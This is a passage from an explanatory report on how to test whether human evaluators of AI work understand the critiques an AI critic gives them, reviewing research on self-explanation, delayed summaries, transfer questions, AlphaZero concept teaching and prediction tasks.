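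Expecting to explain a text still seems to help people understand it. A meta-analysis of seven reports with 289 participants estimated the improvement at about half a standard deviation, though the confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.91. If the effect holds for critiques, evaluators who know they may have to explain any critique would understand somewhat more of them, but would be no better at telling which ones they had not understood.

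### Weak points and remedies

Evaluators who can see the critique while they explain it can rephrase it sentence by sentence without understanding it. Med-IQ's flow chart lets patients consult their materials, which makes sense if the aim is for them to take the right pills at home. For a test of understanding, it would be better to hide the critique and leave the work itself on the screen. Evaluators could then look up how many runs there were, but would have to explain for themselves why that number matters. The evidence for hiding the text is indirect and comes mostly from studies in which people who wrote about a text from memory, after a delay, became better at judging their own understanding.

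Articulate people can also sound as though they understand more than they do, and this could affect their grades, since some teachers looked at length and sentence structure. Removing names takes little effort and has some support from the Dutch study, although the improvement appeared only for keywords and the two experiments differed in other ways. Asking a separate question for each line of the rubric would leave less room for fluent padding. A follow-up question probably helps most, because a well-written paragraph doesn't contain the answer to it.

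Graders may skip the check. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Some people also dislike being asked to explain things back. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* covers seven studies in which teach-back improved comprehension and recall but made patients less satisfied, and in one, patients called it "condescending". Experts who evaluate AI work may well feel the same about explaining a critique back to a colleague.

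The hardest problem to fix is that the grader has to understand the flaw too. A nurse knows when a patient should come back to the hospital, but in scalable oversight nobody may know whether the critique is right. If the AI critic grades evaluators against its own explanation, an evaluator who faithfully repeats the critic's mistake will get full marks. For example, if the critic had misread the log and the system had actually reported an average, Bob's explanation would still be excellent, but his verdict would be wrong. The first line of the rubric should therefore require evaluators to point to where the flaw occurs in the work, and the grader should look there as well.

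To give evaluators practice or to test them, an organisation can avoid the problem by planting flaws, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs in code. Whoever plants a flaw can write the model answer in advance, including how large the flaw is and what would remove it. This shows how well an evaluator explains flaws of a known kind. Real critiques of work that no available expert fully understands would still need a grader who could work out the answer independently.

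## Do self-explanation and delayed summaries make people better judges of their own understanding?

An evaluator can also use self-explanation, which requires no grader. This means explaining to oneself, while reading, what each step of a critique means and why it follows. It could help evaluators understand more of the critiques they read and, separately, help them tell which ones they have understood. The experiments in this section used textbook passages, encyclopedia articles and similar material, so applying their results to critiques of AI work is an extrapolation.

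### Explaining a text to oneself

Michelene Chi and colleagues described self-explanation in 1989, in a study of students learning mechanics from worked examples. The students thought aloud as they studied, and the researchers later compared those who were good at solving new problems with those who were not. The good solvers stopped more often to work out why a step was justified, when it would apply and how it related to the principles in the textbook. They were also better at noticing when they didn't understand something. But nobody had asked the students to explain anything, so stronger students may just do all of this anyway.

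In 1994, Chi and colleagues tested whether asking pupils to explain a text helps them understand it. Fourteen eighth-graders read a passage about the circulation of the blood and explained each line after reading it. Ten others read the passage twice. The pupils who explained improved more from a test before the reading to a test after it. Those who explained the most all developed a correct mental model of the circulation, but many of the other pupils did not. The groups were small, and explaining every line probably took longer than reading twice.

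An evaluator could do the same with the critique of the classifier. When Alice reads that the reported score was the best of 20 runs, she would ask herself why that matters. She might answer that the 20 scores must differ, or there would be no best one, and then wonder why the same method would give different scores. That question would lead her to the role of chance, which is missing from the critique.

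Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled 69 comparisons from 64 reports and found that prompting people to self-explain improved learning by g = 0.55, where g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who was prompted did better than about 71% of those who were not. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary of the meta-analysis for teachers, gives an effect of 0.79 when people studied a text and 0.48 when they solved problems. The larger effect for text is encouraging for people who read critiques, but the two figures come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

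### Learning more and judging better

Suppose Alice understands one of the four critiques of the classifier but feels equally sure that she understands each of them. If self-explanation teaches her a second one, she may still not know which two she is missing. If it only makes her realise which three she doesn't understand, she knows what to ask an expert, even though she has learned nothing more about the flaws.

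Prinz, Golke and Wittwer found an average correlation of 0.24 between judged and actual comprehension in one meta-analysis, and in 2020 they published a second on ways to raise it. The second combined 28 effect sizes from 17 publications, with 2,236 participants. All the tests required readers to make inferences from the text or apply it, and each study had a comparison group that received no help. The average correlation was 0.14 without help and 0.41 with it, an effect of g = 0.46. If we treat these correlations as gammas, readers correctly pick which of two texts they understood better about 57% of the time without help and about 70% with it.

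There were some signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this reduced the effect only to 0.41. Prinz and colleagues also calculated how much each activity improved the test scores themselves. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Activity | Effect sizes | Effect on judging one's understanding (g) | Effect on understanding (g) |
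| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a summary after a delay | 6 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.77) | −0.17 (−0.39 to 0.05) |
| Listing keywords after a delay | 7 | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.27) |
| Completing a diagram after a delay | 2 | 0.72 (0.22 to 1.21) | 0.11 (−0.28 to 0.50) |
| Self-explaining while reading | 2 | 0.34 (−0.20 to 0.89) | 0.37 (−0.09 to 0.82) |
| Drawing a concept map while reading | 2 | 0.47 (−0.08 to 1.03) | 0.67 (0.22 to 1.13) |
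| Reading the text twice | 6 | 0.32 (0.02 to 0.61) | 0.18 (−0.06 to 0.42) |
| Knowing what kind of test to expect | 3 | 0.84 (0.40 to 1.27) | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) |

Delayed summaries are the clearest case of a method that helped people judge their understanding better without improving their test results. Concept maps, which are drawings of how the ideas in a text connect, improved understanding the most. A likely reason is that mapping or explaining a text while reading it makes people build a situation model, whereas writing a summary afterwards only shows them what sort of model they already have.

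The order of the activities in the third column isn't reliable, because the differences between them were not statistically significant and several are based on two studies.

Two studies of self-explanation disagree. In one, students who self-explained had an average gamma of 0.46, compared with 0.08 for those who only read. In the other, the figures were −0.05 and 0.18, so self-explaining seemed to make students' judgements less accurate. The two experiments had very similar participants, texts and procedures. Prinz and colleagues suggest that reading and explaining at the same time may have overwhelmed the self-explainers in the second experiment, who were if anything less likely than the others to base their judgements on how well they understood the text. Self-explanation consistently helped in two further experiments, in which students explained the text to themselves during a second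 reading.

The meta-analysis therefore leaves open whether self-explanation affects people's judgement of their own understanding, because its interval includes both a large benefit and a small harm. Chi's good solvers explained a lot and also noticed their own confusion, but given this result, they can't be treated as proof that the explaining caused the noticing. Evaluators who want to try self-explanation should probably read a critique through once and explain it on the second reading.

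### Why the delay matters

Summaries and keywords help people judge their understanding only if they write them some time after reading. In Thiede and Anderson (2003), *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, students who summarised each text after reading all of them judged their understanding much more accurately than students who summarised each text straight away or wrote nothing. The average gammas in the two experiments were 0.60 and 0.55 after delayed summaries, and 0.28 and 0.23 without summaries.

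The usual explanation relies on Kintsch's levels of understanding. Memory for the surface and the textbase fades quickly, while the situation model lasts longer. Right after reading, people can write a decent summary of a text they did not understand, because they still remember much of what it said. All their summaries then seem to go about equally well, so writing them gives people little sense of which texts they understood. Later, they notice that they have little to write about the texts they understood poorly.

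*Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003) replaced the summaries with short lists of keywords. Sixty-six students read six encyclopedia texts of 1,100 to 1,600 words, on topics such as Norse settlements and naval warfare. One group listed five keywords for each text after reading all six, another listed them right after each text, and a third listed none. Everyone then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test.

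This experiment produced the gamma of about 0.70 for delayed keywords, compared with about 0.27 without keywords. The second meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues reports 0.58 and 0.28 instead, probably because it counted only the questions that required inferences. Even at 0.58, a student would correctly pick the better understood of two texts 79% of the time. Students who wrote keywords immediately were far less accurate than those who waited.

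Thiede and colleagues also tested whether more accurate judgement helps students choose what to study again. After the first test, the students learned their total score but not their scores on individual texts, and chose which texts to reread. The three groups had done equally well on the test and chose about the same number of texts, but differed in which ones they chose. Students who had listed keywords after a delay chose texts on which they had averaged 27% and left out those on which they had averaged 78%. For students who had not listed keywords, the averages were 44% and 55%.

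Everyone then took a second, longer test. On questions they had not seen before, the students with delayed keywords got 66% right, compared with 51% for those with immediate keywords and 55% for those with none. The groups had scored the same on the first test, so the keywords had not taught them anything directly. The delayed-keyword group learned more because they reread the right texts. An evaluator deciding which critiques to reread, or which to take to an expert, faces a similar choice.

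People have to produce something themselves for a delay to improve their judgements. A 2005 follow-up by Thiede and colleagues found no improvement when people only waited before rating their understanding, thought about the text again or read keywords somebody else had written. An AI critic that lists the key points of its own critique would therefore probably not help evaluators judge what they understood.

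Delayed keywords and summaries don't work for everybody. The Dutch sixth-graders whose teachers could not tell what they had understood were no better judges of their own understanding after writing than classmates who wrote nothing. In the meta-analysis, delayed activities had about twice as large an effect on university students as on schoolchildren (0.62 against 0.31), though the difference fell just short of significance. Evaluators of AI work are more like university students in this respect.

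A bigger doubt is whether the same delay would work with critiques. Thiede's students read thousands of words between reading a text and writing its keywords. A critique may be three sentences long, and Alice might still remember a day later that the system picked the best of 20 runs. If her memory of what it said doesn't fade, she will find plenty to write and feel as sure as before that she understood it. Evaluators could work through a long batch of critiques before writing anything, and they could write down why each flaw matters instead of listing keywords, but nobody has tested either approach.

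### Sketches, diagrams and silent ratings

Most of the texts in these experiments were on unrelated topics, whereas critiques of one piece of work overlap. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, gave students a harder set, six excerpts of about 950 words each from one geoscience textbook, on subjects such as cave formation and El Niño. While reading, half of the students sketched the process that each excerpt explained, and they could use simple boxes and arrows. After each excerpt, with text and sketch out of sight, the students predicted how many of five inference questions they would answer correctly.

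Among the 188 students with usable data, those who sketched were more accurate at judging which texts they had understood best (p = 0.003), and they scored higher on the tests, at about 40% compared with 36%. But the average correlation between judgments and test scores across all the students was only 0.19. Those who sketched were also about as overconfident as the others, predicting scores about 12 points too high on average, compared with about 13 points.

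The students who did not sketch judged their understanding least accurately when only some of the excerpts had illustrations. Sketching removed this disadvantage. Critiques will probably be mixed in the same way, since some will include a chart or a few lines of code and others won't.

Only 30% of the sketches showed a cause, a relationship or a comparison. The rest showed only objects, and the students who drew them did worse on the questions for those texts. This is a correlation, so the better sketches may only reflect better understanding. Still, an evaluator who draws 20 dots scattered around a line and circles the highest has shown the reason for the flaw, while a bar for each method shows only the result. Wiley and colleagues also mention a recent study with psychology texts from one course, in which explanation activities improved accuracy slightly, and the improvement was sometimes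 not significant. Improvements for critiques of the same piece of work may be similarly small.

Filling in a diagram gives readers a direct signal of their understanding, because a box they cannot fill is hard to overlook. *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention* (Noushad, Van Gerven and de Bruin, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by van Loon and colleagues in which pupils filled in cause-and-effect diagrams. The more boxes pupils left empty, the lower the score they predicted for themselves (a correlation of −0.64).

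Wrong entries, unlike empty boxes, don't show students that something is missing. Noushad and colleagues asked 31 optometry students in Oman to think aloud while they completed such diagrams and predicted their test scores. The students who predicted badly had put more wrong answers in their boxes and tended to be overconfident. Those who predicted well based their predictions on how well they understood the text, and if anything underestimated themselves. The researchers sorted students into good and poor judges by the gap between predicted and actual scores, so the informative result is how the poor judges went wrong, not how far off they were.

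Self-explanation has the same weakness. It can show Alice that she can't explain why the best score is too high, but it can't show her that an explanation she does have is wrong. If she tells herself that the best run benefited from the practice the system got in the previous 19, her explanation has no gaps, so she will probably feel that she understands. She can find out that she is wrong only from someone else or from a question with a definite answer.

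It would take even less effort to ask evaluators to rate their understanding some time after reading, which might make them think back to the text. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (Hausman and Kubik, 2023) tested whether such ratings help people learn. In the study, 210 people read a text on minerals in five sections. Afterwards, some rated how well they understood particular points, some recalled each section silently, some did both, and some did neither. A week later, the people who had only read the text answered 36% of the questions correctly, and the other three groups together answered 41%. The difference was not significant, though a small benefit remains possible.

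The ratings were not very accurate either. The average gamma was 0.16 for people who only gave ratings and 0.21 for those who first recalled the text in their heads. The test asked for facts stated in the text, so the results are weak evidence about situation models. But they fit the earlier finding that people have to produce something to judge their understanding better. People spent only about 20 seconds recalling each section, and probably stopped as soon as it felt familiar.

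### Explaining a wrong critique can make it more convincing

Researchers have so far assumed the text is correct, as textbooks usually are. But a critique may be wrong, and explaining why a claim is true can make people believe it more, whether or not it is true.

Derek Koehler concluded in a 1991 review that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true for a while tends to raise their confidence in it. People asked to explain a hypothesis start to frame the problem in terms of it, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and look for information that fits. In experiments from 1980, Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people invented case histories that suggested a link between taking risks and being a good or a bad firefighter. Many went on believing in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious. The experiments suggested that they did so partly because they had come up with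 reasons for the link.

This is a serious problem for an evaluator who self-explains a wrong critique. If the critic misread the log and the system actually reported an average, Bob can still correctly explain to himself why the best of 20 scores is too high. Doing so may improve his understanding of the critique but worsen his verdict, because he becomes surer that the system made the mistake.

Explaining can also lead people to look for patterns that are too broad. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had participants learn to sort objects and people into categories, and asked some of them to explain why each item belonged where it did. Those who explained looked for a pattern that covered every item, which hindered their learning when the pattern had exceptions. Similarly, an evaluator who explains several critiques about picking the best result might conclude that choosing among runs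 is always a flaw. The evaluator would then accept a critique that objects to a sound procedure, such as choosing the best run on separate data.

### What should a prompt say?

Evaluators told to "explain why this is a flaw" have to assume that the critique is right and then supply the reasons. Koehler's review suggests that this alone will make them more likely to accept it. There is reason to prefer "explain why this is or is not a flaw", which leaves the verdict open, but nobody seems to have compared the two prompts with critiques of AI work.

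This question gives Bob a reason to check which number the system reported, because the answer might be "it is not a flaw, since this is an average". It is also harder to answer by rephrasing the critique, because evaluators must give their own verdict.

The open wording may not be enough, because evaluators can immediately decide that the critique is right and explain only that side. In 1984 experiments by Lord, Lepper and Preston, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. A stronger prompt would therefore ask for the best reason to think this is a flaw, the best reason to think it isn't, and only then a verdict.

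In Recchia's first experiment, people who read arguments for both answers followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but their probabilities were less accurate overall. The open prompt could have a similar drawback, since an evaluator looking for reasons why reporting the best of 20 runs is acceptable may settle on a bad one and reject a correct critique. The better the critic, the more often the open prompt will cause such mistakes relative to how often it prevents mistakes. It is still the better choice for testing whether the evaluator can judge the critic.

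Asking evaluators to explain a critique or summarize it later will not reveal factual errors in it, so they should first point to the flaw in the work itself, as they would when explaining it to a grader.

Both wordings above ask for a justification, but evaluators might learn more if they first answered a question about the idea behind the critique, such as why 20 runs of one method give 20 different scores. In the figures from Clearing House Unterricht, prompts that asked learners to elaborate on a concept improved learning by 0.87, compared with 0.42 for prompts that asked them to justify something. Prompts that asked them to reflect on their own learning had an effect of 0.19, which was not significant and came from three studies. These prompts came from different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

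Researchers could settle much of this by giving evaluators a mix of correct and deliberately wrong critiques, assigning each person one of the prompts, and counting how often they accept each kind. A prompt that raises acceptance of both kinds equally has made people more agreeable. A good prompt would raise acceptance of the correct critiques only, or lower acceptance of the wrong ones.

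## Can questions about new cases tell understanding from memory?

A question with a definite answer could show Alice that she has explained a critique to herself wrongly, as long as she can't answer it from memory of the critique. Transfer questions meet this condition because they ask people to apply an idea to a case the explanation did not cover. The experiments below tested people on science texts, puzzles, house prices and chess, not on critiques of AI work.

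### Memory questions and inference questions

Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, wrote two five-question tests for each of their texts. Students could answer a memory question from a single sentence in the text. One question asked how many of the world's volcanoes lie around the Pacific, and the text stated that more than half do.

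An inference question about the same text asked where a volcano is least likely to occur. The right answer, the middle of a continent, isn't in the text, which says only that most volcanoes occur on the edges of continents, along island chains or beneath the sea. The reader has to add that the middle of a continent is far from its edges. Other inference questions asked students to apply a claim to a hypothetical situation, or work out what would happen if one link in a chain of causes were missing. The wrong options used much of the text's wording, so recognising familiar phrases didn't help.

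Several checks suggest that memory tests and inference tests measure different things. Letting readers consult the text while answering raised their memory scores but barely changed their inference scores. Prompting them to explain the text to themselves raised mainly their inference scores. Inference scores also correlated at 0.52 with scores on open questions about how and why things happen, compared with only 0.06 for memory scores. However, both tests correlated about equally with a standard reading exam (0.35 and 0.30), so they are not completely separate measures.

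If the first of these results also holds for critiques, evaluators could keep a critique on the screen while answering inference questions about it, but not while explaining it back.

A question tests inference only if the reader hasn't already read the answer. If a critique of the 20 runs mentions that choosing the best run on separate data would have been fine, then a question about that case tests only memory. Anyone who writes questions for evaluators therefore has to check that the critique doesn't already answer them.

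### Telling readers what to expect

Griffin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people judge their understanding better when they know what kind of test is coming. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates followed the usual procedure of reading, predicting and taking tests, but took two kinds of test on each of six texts, one about specific details and one about connections between parts of the text. The researchers told a third of the students to expect questions about details and another third to expect questions about connections. Both groups first practised on three other texts with questions of the kind they expected. The rest knew only that there would be a test.

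The researchers then calculated how well each student's predictions matched their scores on each type of test. Students who were told nothing about the test predicted their memory scores better than their inference scores (d = 0.39, on much the same scale as g). This gap was larger among students who expected questions about details (d = 0.89). Students who expected questions about connections predicted their inference scores better than their memory scores (d = 0.69), and they judged their comprehension more accurately than the other two groups.

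These results fit the earlier evidence that readers judge their understanding by how much of a text they can recall.

The next three experiments looked at why the instruction works:

- In the second, with 80 students, a short description of the test was enough. Practice questions without a description had no effect, perhaps because students took the inference questions for difficult memory questions.
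- In the third, 72 students learned what kind of test to expect only after they had read all the texts. Those who expected questions about connections still predicted their inference scores better than their memory scores (d = 0.57). They could not have read the texts differently, so they must have changed how they judged their understanding.
- In the fourth, with 160 students, the instruction improved judgements of comprehension by d = 0.79 compared with ordinary reading, and self-explanation improved them by d = 0.75. Students who had both did better than those who had only one (d = 0.52).

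The instruction gave students a better idea of which texts they had understood, but it did not improve their understanding, since test scores did not reliably rise in any of the experiments. An organisation could similarly tell evaluators, before they rate their understanding, that it will ask them whether the flaw would still matter if the case were different.

The texts covered unrelated topics, but Griffin and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which students read texts assigned for their research methods course. The instruction combined with self-explanation improved those students' judgements too, and they later scored higher on quizzes.

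### Near and far cases

In psychology, near transfer means applying what one has learned to a very similar case, and far transfer means applying it to a case that seems to have little to do with the original. For example, a mechanic who can repair one engine shows near transfer by repairing a newer model with much the same design.

Barnett and Ceci argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that a century of research had not settled whether far transfer happens, because cases can be far apart in different ways. They describe nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers measure, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose, the social setting, and the modality (for example, whether people write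 or speak). They consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

The demands on memory matter a lot for testing evaluators. Using an idea after being told that it applies is different from noticing that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, separated the two with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would not affect the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

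Before trying the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that converged on it from different sides. In this and later experiments, summarised by Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people solved the puzzle without the story, and about 30% solved it after reading the story. When the researchers then gave a hint to use the story, roughly another 50% solved it.

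About 70 of every 100 people who read the story failed at first, and about 50 of those 70 succeeded after the hint. A grader who took the first failure as proof that someone had not understood the story would have been wrong about most of those 70. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people did significantly better with a hint.

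Applying an idea to a new case is harder when the new case looks different from the original. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use one example as a guide to the next, but people do this much less when the examples come from different fields and look unlike each other. An evaluator who fails a far-transfer question may therefore have understood the critique but not thought of it when answering.

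To test whether an evaluator understood a critique, graders can ask about a new case twice, first without a hint and then with one. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe this comparison as a common way to study whether people retrieve what they know. The answer after the hint is better evidence of understanding, while the answer before it suggests whether the evaluator would notice the same flaw in other work unprompted.

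### Three questions about the best of 20 runs

Suppose that evaluators have read the critique of the classifier, and that it doesn't discuss any other cases. A grader could ask them these questions, which nobody has yet tried out on evaluators:

1. A team writes 20 prompts for a language model, scores all of them on the test set and reports the best score. It compares this with the score of one standard prompt. Is the reported gap likely to be too large?
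2. An AI system trains its new method 20 times and picks the run with the best score on a separate validation set. It then reports that run's score on a test set it has not used before. Is the reported score likely to be too high?
3. A bank looks at 20 fund managers and recommends the one with the highest return last year. Should customers expect about the same return next year?

The first question describes the same flaw in a slightly different setting, and the answer is yes. Nobody trains anything here, so the luck comes from which questions happen to be in the test set. If a prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, its score on 400 random questions will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 such prompts could therefore score up to 3.7 points too high on average. (The real figure would be lower, because all the prompts face the same questions and tend to get the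 same ones right.)

An evaluator who gives this reason has understood that picking the highest of many noisy scores is a problem wherever the noise comes from. A very good answer would add that some prompts really are better than others, so part of the gap may be real. "Yes, they cherry-picked" shows little understanding, since Alice could say it without knowing why cherry-picking matters. Someone who answers no because the team didn't retrain the model may have understood the original critique quite well but thinks the problem is specific to training.

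The second question is about a look-alike, a case that resembles the flawed one but lacks the flaw. The answer is no. If all 20 runs are equally accurate, the winner was lucky on the validation set, and that luck doesn't carry over to the test set, so its test score is as likely to be too low as too high. Alice will probably say yes, because this system also picked the best of 20 runs. Bob will say no and explain that the choice did not depend on the test score.

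The grader should still ask for a reason. Some evaluators may object, correctly, that one run of the new method against one run of the baseline is weak evidence. If the two methods are equally good and scores vary by 1 point, the new method will still come out at least 1.9 points ahead about 9% of the time. That is much less than in the original comparison, where the chance was just under half, but it is not negligible. An evaluator who raises this objection has shown more understanding than the question required. Another evaluator may answer no only because they have heard that using a validation set is good practice. To check this, the grader could ask what would change if the system had looked at the test scores of all 20 runs before choosing.

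The third question is a far case. Customers should expect the top manager of 20 to earn a lower return, relative to the other managers, than last year, because that manager probably had some luck that may not recur. How much lower depends on how much managers differ in skill.

An evaluator who gets this right for the right reason, without a hint, very probably understood the general idea. But a "no" without a reason may come from the familiar warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. An evaluator who answers yes may have misunderstood the critique or may not have connected it with investing, so the grader should ask whether the problem with the 20 runs applies here too. If the evaluator now gets it right, they understood the critique but might miss the same flaw in an unfamiliar setting. If they still say yes, a misunderstanding is more likely, although they may just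 believe that fund managers' results depend almost entirely on skill.

Without the look-alike, an evaluator who thinks every choice of a best result is a flaw would get every verdict right. The questions therefore need to include cases with and without the flaw. Ideally, the look-alikes share the critique's wording and the flawed cases don't, for the same reason that Griffin and colleagues put familiar phrases into their wrong answers.

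### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Writing questions like these requires knowing the right answers, which is a problem when an AI system has knowledge that no human has. The best attempt to test people in that situation comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in the program that people don't have and tested whether top players could learn them.

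The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from those it rejected. They called each pattern a concept and collected chess positions in which it explained AlphaZero's choice. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of the program had not yet learned but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because they were not specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

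Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. They worked in three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations.
3. They tried to solve new positions that used the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned the positions to the first or third phase. They never named or described the concepts, so the players had to work out the common idea from examples. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

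| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. After the teaching, they did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept.

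Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small. Even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as these counts allow, the standard error across the 13 concepts would be about 0.32. That would put the gain about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. The gain is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

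The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. Seeing AlphaZero's strange moves may have just taught the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They did include such a comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions. A similar comparison with strong human players would be valuable, though it would be hard to find enough of them. The researchers call their result a proof of concept.

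One of the concepts shows why look-alikes matter here too. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose the game. A player who had learned only that AlphaZero often sacrifices its queen would get that look-alike position wrong, just as Alice would with the validation set. After studying this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four positions to solving two of four.

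The study shows that new cases can test people on an idea that nobody has fully put into words. Schut and colleagues describe this concept but warn that their descriptions may not capture all of it, so a grader who asked the players to explain it would have had no reliable model answer.

However, the answer key came from AlphaZero. This is reasonable in chess because the program's results against other players show its strength. An AI critic has no such record, so an answer key it wrote would have the same problem as a critic that grades explanations of its own critique. The three questions about the 20 runs avoid this problem because their answers follow from statistics that a person can check.

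### Learning from language models

In the chess study, people learned from examples alone, whereas an AI critic explains itself in words. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could use such explanations. Its 118 participants discussed with a language model how to solve a problem, then had to solve it alone. They generally did better after talking to models with higher benchmark scores, but there were clear exceptions, so evaluators may not always learn more from a stronger AI critic. This test is easier to pass than a question about a new case, because participants who remember the plan from the discussion can carry it out on the same problem.

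*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested novice tutors on new cases. The researchers gave the tutors different written versions of experts' know-how and asked each tutor to reply to five students' mistakes, drawn at random from 104 conversations. A large pool like this would also suit evaluators, since it is hard to prepare answers without knowing which questions will come up.

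People can also get better at working with an AI system without learning what it knows. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, 288 people predicted house prices with help from machine learning models. Models with transparent rules, especially those with only a few, helped people make better predictions on their own afterwards, while opaque or more complicated models helped them learn how to use the AI's advice. An evaluator who has read hundreds of critiques may similarly develop a good sense of when the critic tends to be right. This would improve their verdicts, but it wouldn't help them answer the question about the validation set without the critic.

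## Does predicting what would happen next show that a flaw was understood?

A transfer question only works if somebody already knows the right answer. A prediction task doesn't need this, because the person predicts what will happen in a stated situation before seeing the outcome, and the outcome shows whether they were right. If Alice expects the 1.9-point gap to persist on a new test set, an organisation can check by scoring both models on one. Nobody has to judge her explanation, so the result doesn't depend on how well she writes or what the critic thinks.

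Prediction can also expose a wrong critique, which explaining back can't do if the grader trusts the critic. Suppose the critic misread the log, and the system actually reported the average of its 20 runs for a method that really is better. Bob believes the critic and predicts that the method's advantage will vanish on new data. When it doesn't, he rechecks the log. A prediction can fail because the evaluator misunderstood the critique or because the critique is wrong. To tell which, the grader can first ask the evaluator what should happen if the critique is right.

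The research on prediction comes from science lessons and from experiments on explaining AI systems to their users. None of the studies below asked people to predict the consequences of a flaw in a piece of AI work.

### Predict, observe, explain

Science teachers have used prediction in this way for decades. Joyce (2006), in *Predict, Observe, Explain (POE)*, credits the method to White and Gunstone's 1992 book *Probing Understanding*. It has three steps:

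1. Students write down what they think a demonstration will show, and why.
2. They watch the demonstration.
3. They explain any difference between what they predicted and what they saw.

Writing the prediction down first matters because almost any result seems obvious afterwards. Joyce recommends the method for demonstrations with an immediate result, and says something similar works well in statistics, the subject of the best-of-20 example.

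*Classroom Demonstrations* reports a comparison of different ways to present a demonstration. Students typically praise demonstrations as one of the most interesting parts of a course. But students who only watched one and heard an explanation understood it no better at the end of the semester than students who had never seen it. Students who predicted the outcome first understood it much better. (Predicting probably also takes longer, which may account for some of the benefit.)

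An evaluator who reads a critique and finds it convincing is much like the students who watched and listened. The study is good evidence that predicting helps people learn, but it doesn't show whether a correct prediction proves understanding.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

Researchers in explainable AI use prediction to test whether an explanation tells people how a system works. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two such tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input, and predicts what the system will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an explanation, an input and the system's output, and says what would have to change for the system to give a different output. Later researchers mostly change the input themselves and ask the person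 to predict the new output, because that is easier on a large scale.

Suppose a system rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. In forward simulation, someone predicts what the system will decide about the next applicant. In the later form of counterfactual simulation, they predict whether it would still reject this applicant if the debts were half as large. Similarly, an evaluator would predict the result of another comparison with the same flaw, and how the result changes when the flaw is removed.

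Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tasks with 32 undergraduates. One AI system classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made the same predictions before and after seeing explanations, so that any improvement would come from the explanations. They had to answer every question, and in forward simulation the explanations never covered the cases they had to predict. The researchers chose cases so that the system was wrong in half of them, because otherwise students could have scored well by simply giving the true answer.

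Of the five kinds of explanation, only two clearly helped anywhere. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an output, raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 points from an average of 71%. A method that shows the most similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points from 63%. Even these results need some caution, because Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, based on overlapping data, and with a 5% threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

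The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that explanations with higher ratings led to more correct predictions, although their data could not rule out a modest link.

### People who could predict the model but not correct it

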